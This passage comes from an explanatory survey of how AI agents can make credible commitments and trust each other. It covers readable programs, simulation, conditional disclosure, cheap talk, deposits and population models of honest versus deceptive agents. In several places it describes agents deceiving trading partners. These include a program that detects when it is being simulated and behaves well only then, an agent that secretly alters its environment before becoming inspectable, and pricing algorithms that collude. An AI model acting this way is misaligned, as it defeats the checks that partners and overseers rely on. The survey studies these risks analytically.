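If *e* is below one half, this increases with *q*, so B does best by always sending, which earns it 2. Choosing *e* means trading off speed against protection.

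| *e* | B's payoff if it always withholds | A's payoff against that B | Average simulations when both use the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 |

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. When A and B dealt repeatedly, retaliation worked if the probability of another deal was at least one half. Here the agents trade only once, and the probability of another simulation, 1 − *e*, takes the place of the probability of another deal.

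The simulation program cooperates with many programs that differ from it, but usually not with Tennenholtz's matching program. The matching program withholds cooperation because the simulation program's text differs from its own, so the simulation program usually withholds cooperation too.

If three agents' programs each simulate both of the others, the process may never stop, because every simulation can start two more. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, calculate the probability that it stops, which is only about 1 per cent when *e* is 1 per cent.

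This can be fixed by treating the simulations as rounds of an imaginary repeated game. Each program draws a random number that determines which round it is in, then simulates the others only in earlier rounds. The programs also need to store their results, because otherwise they would repeat the same simulations so often that the expected running time would be infinite.

If all the programs have access to the same random numbers, they can support any feasible payoffs that give every agent strictly more than it could secure alone, which is almost everything Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation cannot always do as well without shared random numbers.

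Their counterexample involves three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off with the gold while the others cooperate gets 14 and leaves them nothing. The other two can stop this by both hiring lawyers, which gives everyone 9, but one lawyer isn't enough. A pirate can exploit this by defecting only three quarters of the time. The other two simulate that pirate separately, so they often fail to hire lawyers together, and the defector averages at least 10.66. Cooper and colleagues show that no program relying only on simulation can fix this without shared randomness.

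The data deal doesn't have this problem, because sending changes each agent's payoff by the same amount whatever the other agent does. Cooper and colleagues show that when payoffs add up in this way, their programs can support the same range of outcomes without shared random numbers.

### Revealing private information on conditions

In the work described so far, each agent knows what the deal is worth to the other. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that have private information, such as their strength or how much they value a deal, and can prove it if they choose.

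In the main example, two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1 proposes a split, and if Country 2 refuses, they fight. Only Country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak. Suppose, for illustration, Country 2 wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, and fighting costs each side 0.1. A strong Country 2 then accepts no less than 0.7, while a weak one accepts as little as 0.3.

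An offer of 0.7 always leaves Country 1 with 0.3. An offer of 0.3 leaves it with 0.7 if Country 2 is weak. If Country 2 is strong, the low offer leads to war, which gives Country 1 an average of 0.1. Country 1 should therefore make the low offer whenever it thinks Country 2 is weak with probability above one third. If Country 2 turns out to be strong, they fight and waste 0.2 between them.

A strong Country 2 could avoid the war by letting inspectors in. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences, which Country 1 could then attack. Country 2 keeps them out because revealing its strength would bring it an offer of only 0.7, the same as it expects from war, and would expose it to the attack.

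DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by letting each agent make its disclosure depend on the other's program. Country 2 could commit to admitting the inspectors only if Country 1's program offers 0.8 to a strong opponent and leaves the weak point alone. Country 1 would then get 0.2 instead of 0.1, and Country 2 would get 0.8 instead of 0.7. If Country 1 submitted a different program, it would learn nothing.

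DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with such commitments, agents can reach in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give each agent at least what it could secure if the others punished it while withholding their information. These include every efficient outcome that meets this condition, meaning one in which no agent could do better without another doing worse.

Two features of the arrangement make this possible. First, agents prove their information instead of just reporting it, so the outcome doesn't have to remove every reason to lie, a requirement that can make efficiency impossible in ordinary bargaining. Second, an agent that submits the wrong program learns nothing, so the others can punish it without first giving it information to use against them. They would lose this protection if they disclosed their information unconditionally.

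DiGiovanni and Clifton also adapt Oesterheld's simulation program to this setting, treating "disclose and carry out the agreed action" as cooperation. Their version discloses unconditionally with some probability so that the simulations end. This lets a dishonest opponent gain a little, but the gain shrinks as the probability of unconditional disclosure falls.

### What reading a program takes for granted

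All these results assume that the program an agent shows is the program it runs. Suppose B shows A the matching program, and A believes with probability *c* that B is running it and that B will otherwise withhold. A gets 2*c* on average by submitting the matching program and 1 by always withholding, so it needs to be more than 50 per cent confident that the code is genuine. A needed the same confidence in B under a contract that bound A but offered no compensation if B withheld. A now has to trust whatever shows that the code is genuine, rather than B's intentions. Special hardware can provide some of this assurance.

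B can also exploit simulation if its program can detect when A is simulating it, by sending in the simulation and withholding in the real exchange. A copies the simulated B and sends, so B gets 3 and A gets 0. DiGiovanni and Clifton hide the depth of the simulation from the programs for this reason. Even genuine code can mislead if its behaviour depends on something outside it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the example of an agent that makes itself easy to inspect after secretly changing something relevant in its environment.

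The reader must also be able to use the program. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. A can simulate a program without understanding it, but needs a complete working copy and the inputs B will receive, and a firm may not want to give a rival either. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that independently trained AI systems could find one another harder to understand than people do, since people share an evolutionary history. Cooper and colleagues also point out that programs can be prompts written in ordinary language, and researchers have begun to test whether language models can write and read programs for such games.

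Publishing code can also reveal too much. B's program might contain the price its firm is willing to pay, and A would then learn it before any condition on disclosure takes effect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for strategy separate from the code that holds private information. Or the agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies read each other in full and report only what the commitments allow. If a copy tried to pass on anything else, the environment would delete its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that current AI systems lack the transparency and the ability to commit that their theory assumes.

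Finally, cooperation usually requires each agent to be able to read the other's program. If A can read B's program but B can't read A's, B's action can't depend on what A does. A should then withhold no matter what it reads, and B, expecting this, should withhold too.

If only one party is tempted to cheat, it is enough for the other to read that party's program. Cooper and colleagues describe an investor who can keep 3 dollars or send them to a partner. Money sent doubles to 6 dollars, and the partner can keep it all or return 4. If the investor simulates the partner once and invests only when the simulated partner is fair, a partner that cheats a quarter of the time averages 2.25 dollars, more than the 2 it earns by always being fair. If the investor simulates the partner twice and requires fairness both times, the partner no longer gains by cheating.

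### When transparency does harm

Some agents cooperate only because they can't predict each other. Critch and colleagues describe a program called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Two copies of it both defect if they can search long enough for a proof, even though CUPOD looks more generous than the cautious DUPOC and never defects against an opponent that cooperates. A proof that both will defect would cause them to defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and they find it. With a short enough limit on the search, they would miss the proof and cooperate.

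Critch and colleagues warn that institutions with a similar attitude could start defecting as soon as they became transparent. They advise institutions to adopt the cautious policy first, so that greater understanding leads to cooperation. That would avoid this failure, but owners would need to know which kind of policy they have, and a trained network might not fit either description.

Such surprises also raise a doubt about program equilibrium itself. The concept assumes that owners choose their programs well given what the others choose, but Critch and colleagues argue that owners who can't predict the result of a single game can't do this. They conjecture that the cautious program defects against the trusting one, which cooperates, but this is still an open problem even though both programs are only a few lines long. Owners could limit themselves to programs whose behaviour they understand,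 such as Oesterheld's, but they would have to hope that others did the same.

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that transparency also makes threats more credible. In the game of Chicken, a driver who promises to go straight may be bluffing. If the driver instead publishes a program that always goes straight, the other driver does best to swerve, but if both publish such programs, they crash.

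In the data deal, an owner could claim most of the gains by committing first. Suppose A's owner irrevocably publishes a program that sends 51 per cent of the time if B's program always sends, and otherwise never sends. B gets 1.02 if it always sends and at most 1 if it doesn't, so it should always send, which gives A 2.49. If both owners publish such programs at once, neither program always sends, so neither sends at all and both agents get 1.

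B would lose only 0.02 by refusing, while A would lose 1.49. If B is known to reject lopsided terms, A's owner has no reason to propose them. The owners could also submit their programs simultaneously, as Tennenholtz assumes, so that neither can commit first. They would still need compatible ideas of what is fair. DiGiovanni and Clifton think that developers may have to coordinate on target outcomes in advance, or build agents that can accept several.

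Cooperation can also hurt people who aren't part of it. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that firms are supposed to compete on price, and that cooperation between their pricing algorithms would be collusion. Programs that can read each other could keep prices high without a contract, so a regulator looking for an agreement might find only the two published programs.

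## Theory of promises and commitments when agents can lie

When B says it will send its half of the data, A may have no contract to enforce the promise and no way to read B's program. B could be lying about what it plans to do, how much it values the deal, or whether it has committed itself. Economists have studied these lies separately. Better enforcement helps much more against some of them than against others.

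### Lying about a plan

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that even a selfish speaker can have a reason to be honest when messages don't directly affect payoffs, because a misled listener may do something that hurts the speaker too. The paper disagrees both with economists who doubt that anyone would tell the truth when lying has no direct penalty and with those who assume that players who can talk will settle on the best available equilibrium.

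Two tests have been suggested for a statement about a plan. The statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry out the plan.

In one example, two colleagues want to have dinner together in a town with three good restaurants and a poor one by the station. Eating together is worth 3 to each of them at a good restaurant and 1 at the poor one, and eating apart is worth nothing or less. If one tells the other "I'm off to restaurant 2", her statement passes both tests. She wouldn't want to send him there if she were going somewhere else, and once she thinks he believes her, she wants to go there herself. Without talking, they might both pick the restaurant by the station because it is the obvious meeting place, and get only 1.

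B's promise to send its half in the data deal fails both tests. B gets 2 more if A sends, whether or not B plans to send, so it wants A to believe the promise even when it plans to break it. Being believed also doesn't give B a reason to send.

Many cases fall between the dinner and the data deal. Suppose only B knows the quality of its data, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and A decides how much to invest in using it. A wants its investment to match the true quality, while B wants A to think the quality is 0.1 higher than it is. A can't trust an exact figure from B, because if A subtracts 0.1 to correct for exaggeration, B will add 0.2. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that B can still tell A something, but in effect only which interval the quality falls in.

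With these numbers, B can say "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. A then assumes the average of the interval, 0.15 or 0.65. If the true quality is 0.2, B would like A to believe 0.3. Saying "low" puts A's estimate 0.15 below that, and saying "high" puts it 0.35 above. B therefore tells the truth, because the only exaggeration available is too large. If B wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, A would learn nothing even from this crude message.

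Agents can also agree that they should coordinate but disagree about how. Suppose two agents each prefer their own firm's file format, but both would rather use the same format than different ones. Farrell and Rabin think that if only one agent announces its choice, the announcement would settle the matter, because it passes both tests. If both announce their own format at once, neither announcement settles it, and the agents can lose much of the benefit of coordinating by arguing over which format to use.

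### Aumann's doubt about the Stag Hunt

In the data deal with updates, B's promise was decent evidence because a B that planned to withhold got 1 whatever A did. Suppose taking without giving is worth 1.5 instead of 1. Each agent still does better by sending if the other sends, so B's promise is self-committing. But a B that plans to withhold now gets 1.5 if A sends and 1 if A doesn't, so it too wants A to believe the promise.

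The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that the parties learn nothing from an agreement to cooperate in games of this kind, because each would agree whether or not it meant to comply. Farrell and Rabin find the argument strong but suspect that talking would still help people a good deal.

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested this with 252 people in Barcelona. In the version of the game that matches Aumann's, players got 90 each if both cooperated and 70 each if both played safe. If only one cooperated, that player got 0 and the other got 80. Over three versions of the game, both players cooperated 86 per cent of the time when one could send the other a written note stating the sender's intended move, and 16 per cent of the time when neither could.

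The result depended on when the sender chose its move. If it had to choose before writing the note, both players cooperated only 38 per cent of the time. The economist Joseph Farrell had predicted something like this. A sender that hasn't decided yet may expect the other player to believe its note, which makes cooperating its best move, whereas a sender that has already decided is only trying to influence the other player.

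Charness also reports an earlier experiment in which both players sent messages. They announced cooperation 81 per cent of the time but cooperated only 42 per cent. When Charness used the same payoffs but had only one player send a message, cooperation was about as high as in his other games, so the payoffs don't seem to explain the lower rate in the earlier experiment.

His subjects were quite willing to lie when they gained by it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same kind of note, senders announced cooperation 71 times out of 90 and kept their word 7 times. This result is much closer to what the theory predicts and suggests that the notes worked in the Stag Hunt because a sender who was believed also did best by keeping their word.

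Aumann's doubt also applies to repeated deals. If two agents expect to trade often enough, a promise to cooperate until the other defects is self-committing, because retaliation makes it an equilibrium. But an agent that means to cheat in the first deal would make the same promise. Farrell and Rabin discuss this with the example of two firms inviting each other to restrict output. They point out that competition law forbids such talk, even though it binds nobody, on the suspicion that it works, and that experiments generally support this suspicion.

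### Promises that people keep at a cost

People sometimes keep a promise even when they would gain by breaking it. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied a game that resembles an employer hiring a worker whose effort it can't observe. If the employer doesn't hire, each gets 5 dollars. If it does, a worker who shirks gets 14 dollars and the employer gets nothing. A worker who makes an effort gets 10 dollars, and the employer gets 12 dollars with a probability of five sixths and otherwise nothing. Because the employer can get nothing in either case, it can never prove that the worker shirked.

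Without messages, 44 per cent of workers made an effort, although a selfish worker would shirk and an employer that expected this wouldn't hire. When workers could first send the employer a note in their own words, 67 per cent made an effort. The share of pairs in which the employer hired and the worker made an effort rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Notes from the employer to the worker had no such effect.

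In this experiment and a variant with a better outside option, 79 per cent of the workers who promised to make an effort did so, compared with 33 per cent of those who didn't promise. This may be partly because workers who already meant to make an effort were more likely to promise it. Comparing games with and without notes avoids this problem, since the workers didn't choose which game they played.

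Charness and Dufwenberg think that workers kept their promises out of guilt about disappointing the employer. On this account, a promise raises the employer's expectations, and a worker who knows this would feel guilty about shirking. In line with this, workers who made an effort believed that employers expected more of them. But workers might simply dislike breaking their word, whatever the employer expects. And workers who planned to make an effort might have assumed that employers could predict it, in which case the belief didn't cause the effort.

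In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) separated the two explanations by switching partners. His 192 subjects exchanged messages in pairs, and a random draw then gave one member of each pair the same choice as the worker. In half the pairs, the person choosing got a new partner and could read what someone else had promised that partner. The partners didn't know whether a switch had happened, so they had the same reason to expect cooperation either way.

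People who had promised to cooperate did so 73 per cent of the time with the partner they had promised, but only 54 per cent of the time with a new partner who had received the same promise from somebody else. That was about as often as people who had promised nothing. Those who had promised thought both kinds of partner had similar expectations, so guilt about disappointing them would have produced similar behaviour in both cases. Vanberg therefore concludes that people care about keeping their own word.

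Another possibility is that subjects behaved well because the experimenters were watching. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind repeat of Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, with results statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

These experiments don't refute the theory of cheap talk, which assumes that agents care only about the payoffs in the table. If breaking a promise feels as bad as losing more than 4 dollars, the worker's true payoffs favour effort. An AI agent would behave the same way only if its training or instructions had given it a similar dislike of lying, and its trading partners would need some reason to believe it had that dislike.

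### Lying about preferences

Suppose A owns a data set that B wants to buy. Keeping the data to itself is worth *c* to A, and having the data is worth *v* to B. Each agent knows only its own value, and both know that the other's is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. They should trade whenever *v* is greater than *c*. This happens half the time, and the average gain when it does is 1/3, so trading exactly when they should would produce an average gain of 1/6 per pair of agents.

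In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no contract can ensure that two agents trade exactly when the buyer values the good more than the seller does, if both are free to refuse the contract, no outsider subsidises it, and each agent reports whatever value serves its own interest. The theorem applies whenever the ranges of their possible values overlap, so that neither agent can be sure there is a gain to share.

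The reason is that traders must earn at least as much by being honest as by lying. Under perfect trading, a buyer with a value of 0.60 trades 60 per cent of the time. A buyer with a value of 0.61 could get the same terms by claiming a value of 0.60, and would then earn 0.01 more than the first buyer whenever it traded, or 0.006 more on average. To keep it honest, the contract must let it earn at least that much more when it tells the truth. Adding up these differences from a value of zero, a buyer with value *v* must earn at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, sellers must also earn at least 1/6 on average. The contract would therefore have to pay out at least 1/3 on average, but trade creates only 1/6.

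The best possible contract allows trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. The difference *d* = *v* − *c* has density 1 − *d* between 0 and 1, so the average gain is

∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d*, taken from 1/4 to 1, which equals 9/64.

| Rule | Chance of trade | Average gain | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade whenever *v* exceeds *c* (impossible without a subsidy) | 50% | 1/6 | 100% |
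| Trade when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4 | 28% | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2, which either agent can refuse | 25% | 1/8 | 75% |

A simple procedure can reach 9/64. Each agent submits a sealed price, and they trade at the midpoint if B's offer is at least as high as A's demand. In one equilibrium, B offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and A asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. If the data is worth 0.6 to B and 0.4 to A, B offers about 0.48 and A asks for about 0.52, so they don't trade, although both would have gained at a price of 0.5.

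Perfect enforcement doesn't remove this loss, because the theorem already assumes that everyone carries out the contract exactly, and B breaks no term when it offers 0.48 for data worth 0.6.

The loss disappears if one of the assumptions fails. If the data is certain to be worth less than 0.4 to A and more than 0.6 to B, a fixed price of 0.5 always works. Agents that trade regularly could sign a contract before either knows what a particular data set is worth to it, and give up the right to refuse later. Enforcement helps in that case, because an agent will sometimes want to back out once it learns what the data is worth to it. Agents that can prove their values can also use the conditional disclosure that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose.

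Farrell and Rabin cite a 1995 experiment in which people who could talk while bargaining gained more than the theorem's upper limit. They take this as a sign that some people tell the truth despite the incentive to lie.

Even selfish agents can reveal something about their preferences if each message has a drawback. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, examined millions of online negotiations and found that items listed at multiples of 100 dollars received offers 8 to 12 per cent lower but were 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use a round number to show that they will accept less to sell faster. Patient sellers would rather wait for a better offer, so they have no reason to do the same.

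In conflicts, private information can do far more harm than preventing a sale. Clifton draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that one reason rational states go to war is that they have private information about their chances of winning and an incentive to misrepresent it. Clifton notes that two countries that agreed on those chances could award a disputed territory by a simulated war and avoid a real one. But each would want the simulator to overestimate its own army, so they would first need a way to keep each other from lying about their strength.

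### Lying about a commitment

A commitment is useful only if the other party knows about it. The economist Kyle Bagwell showed in 1995 that even a tiny chance of error in observing a commitment could make it worthless. His example has the payoffs below. As an illustration, Firm 1 builds a large or a small plant, and Firm 2 then decides whether to compete or back off.

| | Firm 2 backs off | Firm 2 competes |
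|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 builds large** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Firm 1 builds small** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Firm 1 earns 1 more with a small plant than with a large one, whatever Firm 2 does. But if Firm 2 sees the plant before deciding, it backs off when the plant is large and competes when it is small. Firm 1 therefore builds a large plant and earns 5 instead of 4.

Now suppose Firm 2 relies on a report about the plant that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If Firm 1 is certain to build large, Firm 2 should treat any report of a small plant as a mistake and back off whatever the report says. But if Firm 2 ignores the report, Firm 1 should build small and get 6. Building large therefore can't be part of an equilibrium in which neither firm randomises. In the only such equilibrium, Firm 1 builds small and Firm 2 competes, which gives Firm 1 just 4. The same argument works if the report is wrong one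 time in a million.

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that the result holds only if the firms cannot randomise their choices. With an error rate of 1 per cent, there is also an equilibrium in which Firm 1 builds large 99 per cent of the time. A report of a small plant is then as likely to be true as false, so Firm 2 is indifferent between backing off and competing. If Firm 2 always backs off after a report of a large plant, and does so 49 per cent of the time after a report of a small one, Firm 1 gets about 4.99 from either size and so has no reason to change. As the error rate shrinks, Firm 1's payoff approaches 5.

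The equilibrium with a payoff of 4 still exists. Van Damme and Hurkens argue that a formal theory of how players choose between equilibria selects the better one, but their argument is convincing only if one accepts that theory.

The data deal has the same structure when A tries to commit by showing its program. Suppose A can run either a program that sends if and only if B sends or one that always withholds, and B's check of the program is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If B is sure that A runs the conditional program, it will ignore a failed check, so A can switch to withholding and get 3. In the equilibrium with randomisation, A runs the conditional program 99 per cent of the time, B sends after about 49 per cent of failed checks, and A gets about 1.995. The errors in checking cause almost no loss, but the equilibrium requires B to send at that rate after failed checks, and B has no particular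 reason to do so because it is then indifferent between sending and withholding.

B's owner might do better by programming B to obey the check every time. A then gets 1.99 on average with the conditional program and only 1.02 by always withholding. This works only if A knows that B will obey the check, so A also has to observe a commitment by B.

The errors in Bagwell's model are accidental, but A could also try to fool the check. If a withholding program passes with probability *s*, A gets 1 + 2*s* on average from showing it to a B that follows the check's result. The conditional program gets A 1.99, so A gains from forgery only if *s* is above 0.495. A check that catches a little over half of all forgeries therefore removes A's incentive to forge, but only if B acts on every failure, including those it suspects are mistakes.

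### What makes a signal hard to fake

A promise in the data deal is uninformative because a liar can make it as easily as an honest agent. The economist Michael Spence showed in the 1970s that an action that takes money or effort can reveal what words can't, provided that it is worthwhile only for those who have the quality in question. *Signaling Games* (2007) surveys applications of this *signalling* in advertising, finance and biology.

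Suppose B is either a lasting agent that expects four deals with A or a disposable one whose owner will delete it after the first. If A trusts a lasting B and both cooperate, B earns 8 over the four deals instead of 4, a gain of 4. If A trusts a disposable B, B takes A's half and earns 3 instead of 1, a gain of only 2. If B publicly destroys 3 before the first deal, A can infer that B is lasting, because a disposable agent would lose more than it gained from being trusted. But a lasting B then loses three quarters of its own gain. B has to destroy more than 2 to show that it is lasting, so it always keeps less than half of what it gains from being trusted.

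Proving a claim can cost less than backing it with a wasteful signal. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with games of verifiable disclosure, in which agents can withhold information but can't lie. Silence becomes informative in these games. Suppose sellers have data sets worth 1, 2, 3 or 4, in equal numbers, and each can prove its quality for free. If none did, buyers would pay the average of 2.5, so the sellers with data sets worth 3 or 4 would prove it. Buyers would then pay the silent sellers 1.5, so those with data sets worth 2 would do the same, and only the sellers with the worst data sets would stay silent.

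This reasoning fails if proof is expensive, if some sellers have no proof to give, or if the proof reveals other information that a rival could exploit. It also works better for facts than for plans. B can prove how many rows its file has, but it can't prove what it will do tomorrow unless it can prove which program it will be running.

The cheapest protection is often a loss that falls only on liars. If B puts down a deposit that it forfeits by withholding its half, an honest B gets all its money back. Similarly, Geffner's shopkeeper, who guarantees a refund on defective goods, loses nothing by the guarantee if he is honest. Unlike destroying money, a deposit requires an enforcer that can establish whether B sent its half.

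The size of the deposit needed also depends on the kind of liar A has in mind. Suppose both agents put down deposits and A sends. If B acts on its payoffs, a deposit above 1 is enough to make it keep its promise, as with any penalty in the data deal. But B's plan may be fixed, perhaps because its owner has told it to withhold in every deal. Such a B gets 1 if it makes no promise and A withholds, and 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 if it lies and loses a deposit of 1.5, so it is still better off lying. Only a deposit above 2 makes it prefer to stay silent, and only then can A infer what B intends to do from its willingness to put down the deposit.

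## Population models: whether honest agents survive among deceivers

A deposit reveals what B intends only if someone can enforce its loss. Without an enforcer, A may still be able to judge what kind of agent B is. Economists and biologists study such judgements with population models, in which each agent belongs to a type with fixed behaviour and agents meet in random pairs. Types that earn more become more common, either because they reproduce faster or because others copy them. If deceivers earn more than honest agents, they spread until few honest agents are left to exploit.

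### Dispositions that others can recognise

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straight maximiser always takes the action that gets it the most. A constrained maximiser keeps a fair agreement if it expects the other party to keep it too, and otherwise acts like a straight maximiser. In the data deal, a constrained maximiser that has already received B's half still sends its own, although it would get 3 instead of 2 by withholding it.

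How much an agent earns depends on how well others can see its disposition. If agents are transparent, a constrained maximiser gets 2 from its own kind and 1 from straight maximisers. A straight maximiser gets 1 from everybody, because nobody sends to it. If agents are opaque, others treat both kinds alike, and the straight maximiser earns 1 more each time the constrained one would have sent. Gauthier thought people are translucent, meaning others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not perfectly.

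In *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, Jordan Howard Sobel describes Gauthier's reasoning about transparent agents as a competition between two arguments. Gauthier rejects the one that favours straight maximisers because they can cooperate when it suits them and exploit a partner when they get the chance. He replies that transparent straight maximisers don't get the chance. His argument is about which disposition to have, and withholding still earns more once the other agent has decided to send.

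The economist Robert Frank made a similar argument about emotions in 1987. A person who would feel guilty about cheating gives up money whenever cheating is safe. But if others can recognise a conscience, perhaps from a blush, they will offer that person deals they would refuse to someone without one.

Frank didn't expect honest people to take over completely, because checking who is honest takes effort and is less useful when cheats are rare. Suppose checking in the data deal lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1 and always reveals the partner's type. If a share *x* of agents are honest, an honest agent that checks everyone gets 1 + *x* − 0.1, while one that sends to everyone without checking gets 2*x*. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 10 per cent of agents are deceivers. With fewer deceivers, honest agents do better by not checking, and deceivers can then spread again. Honest agents that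 check, honest agents that don't, and deceivers all earn 1.8 when 90 per cent of agents are honest and 44 per cent of the honest ones send without checking.

### When deceivers pass as honest

Real checks are also sometimes wrong. Suppose conditional cooperators always recognise each other but mistake a deceiver for a cooperator with probability *m*. They send to every agent they take for a cooperator and withhold from the rest, while deceivers always withhold.

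Two cooperators get 2 each. When a cooperator meets a deceiver, it gets 0 if fooled and 1 if not, or 1 − *m* on average, and the deceiver averages 1 + 2*m*. Two deceivers get 1 each. If cooperators make up a share *x* of the population, the average payoffs are

cooperator: 2*x* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *m*)
deceiver: 1 + 2*mx*.

Cooperators earn more if *x* is greater than *m*/(1 − *m*).

| Chance that a deceiver passes as honest (*m*) | Share of cooperators needed |
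|---|---|
| 5% | more than 5.3% |
| 10% | more than 11% |
| 20% | more than 25% |
| one third | more than 50% |
| 40% | more than 67% |
| 50% or above | impossible |

This share is a tipping point. If *m* is 0.2 and cooperators start at 30 per cent of agents, they earn more than deceivers and spread until they take over, but if they start at 20 per cent, they die out. Once deceivers pass half the time, cooperators lose even when almost everyone cooperates, because a lone deceiver averages at least 2.

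Cooperators might also fail to recognise each other. If each recognises another cooperator with probability *k*, the share of cooperators needed rises to *m*/(*k* − *m*). With *k* at 0.8 and *m* at 0.2, that share rises from a quarter to a third. If only one of two cooperators fails to recognise the other, it accidentally exploits the other and gets 3 while the other gets 0. If both fail, each gets 1. A cooperator therefore averages 1 + *k* with its own kind instead of 2, whether or not the mistakes tend to coincide.

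In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) adds accidental exploitation to Gauthier's argument and examines which degrees of translucency are possible. He still finds the argument defective as an account of rational choice, because it arguably applies only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. This is a problem for an owner deciding which kind of agent to release while other owners decide too, because the share of cooperators then depends on all their choices. The objection doesn't apply to a population model, where nobody chooses a type.

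### Secret handshakes and their imitators

A new type of agent starts out rare, so it is hard to see how cooperators could reach 25 per cent of a population of deceivers. They could if they had a signal that nobody had learned to imitate, because *m* would then be zero, and so would the share they needed.

The economist Arthur Robson described such a signal in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). Suppose every agent in a market withholds, and a few new agents start their first message with a code no one else uses. The new agents send to partners that use the code and withhold from all others. They get 1 from the old agents, as everyone does, and 2 from each other, so they spread. Economists call the code a secret handshake.

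Eventually, an agent appears that uses the code and withholds anyway. It gets 3 from each agent that trusts the code, and its type spreads until the code no longer predicts cooperation and every agent gets 1 again. Robson therefore concluded that a handshake can produce cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma only temporarily.

In the version of the deal with updates, an agent that takes without giving gets 1 and one that cooperates gets 2, so imitators have nothing to gain and cooperation lasts. Robson argued that handshakes also seem to make cooperation ultimately inevitable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation can be an equilibrium there, and the handshake is needed only to move the population from a bad equilibrium to a better one.

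Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, study what happens after the imitators win. A new group with a different handshake can invade, and imitators then undermine that handshake too, so the population cycles between cooperation and defection. In their simulations, cooperation could last for long periods. There was most cooperation when mutual cooperation was much better than mutual defection and cheating a cooperator gained little, although in some cases a larger gain from cheating led to more cooperation. A signal that takes too many resources for deceivers to copy would avoid the cycle, but honest agents would have to spend those resources too.

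### Preferences that others can or cannot see

Gauthier's and Frank's arguments can also be put in terms of preferences. An agent might prefer sending when its partner sends, even though withholding would earn its firm more. In economists' models of how preferences evolve, agents act on what they want, but their actual payoffs determine which agents spread.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that if agents can always or nearly always see each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes can be stable. In the data deal, that means both agents send. If preferences are invisible, stable behaviour has to be an equilibrium of the game with its actual payoffs, so both withhold. An agent that cared only about its payoffs could enter a population of cooperators, withhold every time and earn 3, and the others would not treat it differently.

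Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, point out that an agent's ability to hide or read preferences would itself evolve. In their model, every agent has a set of preferences and a cognitive level, a whole number starting at 1. Level 1 carries no penalty, and the penalty grows with each level without limit. It could be the energy an animal uses for a larger brain, or the useful skills that agents who learn from each other neglect while learning to deceive.

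When two agents meet, only the one with the higher level can deceive the other, and it succeeds with a probability that depends on both levels. A successful deceiver sees its victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim then chooses what it likes best given that belief.

The deceiver can't make its victim take an action that the victim would dislike no matter what it believed. In the data deal, the deceiver can therefore fool a conditional cooperator but not an agent that always withholds.

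If the attempt fails, or both agents have the same level, each sees the other's preferences correctly, and they play an equilibrium of the game defined by those preferences. Types then spread according to their payoffs minus the cost of their cognitive level. A population is stable if no small group of newcomers, whatever their preferences and levels, can earn more than the existing agents.

### The price of being able to deceive

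Heller and Mohlin first show that a stable population must be efficient, at least in games like the data deal where no two outcomes give an agent the same payoff or produce the same total. If the agents with the highest level did badly when they met each other, newcomers with the same level could cooperate among themselves, behave just like the existing agents towards everyone else, and earn more. The argument is the same as Robson's handshake, except that the newcomers recognise each other by their preferences instead of a code.

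Two types might each cooperate among themselves but do badly when they meet. This mix can't last either, because whichever type becomes slightly more common meets its own kind more often, earns more and grows further. All stable behaviour is therefore efficient, even if deception takes little effort and nearly always works, because agents at the same level cannot deceive each other.

This doesn't guarantee that a stable population exists. Everyone in it would also have to be at level 1, since a higher level would be a burden with no benefit when all agents cooperate anyway. Deceivers could easily exploit such a population.

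Suppose being at level *n* reduces newcomers' payoff by *k* and lets them deceive level-1 agents with probability *q*. If *g* is the gain from cheating a cooperator, newcomers average 2 + *qg* − *k* in the data deal, while cooperators get 2. Deceivers therefore spread if *g* exceeds *k*/*q*. Heller and Mohlin call the lowest value of *k*/*q* over all levels above 1 the effective cost of deception. They prove that an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain from deviating is no greater than this cost.

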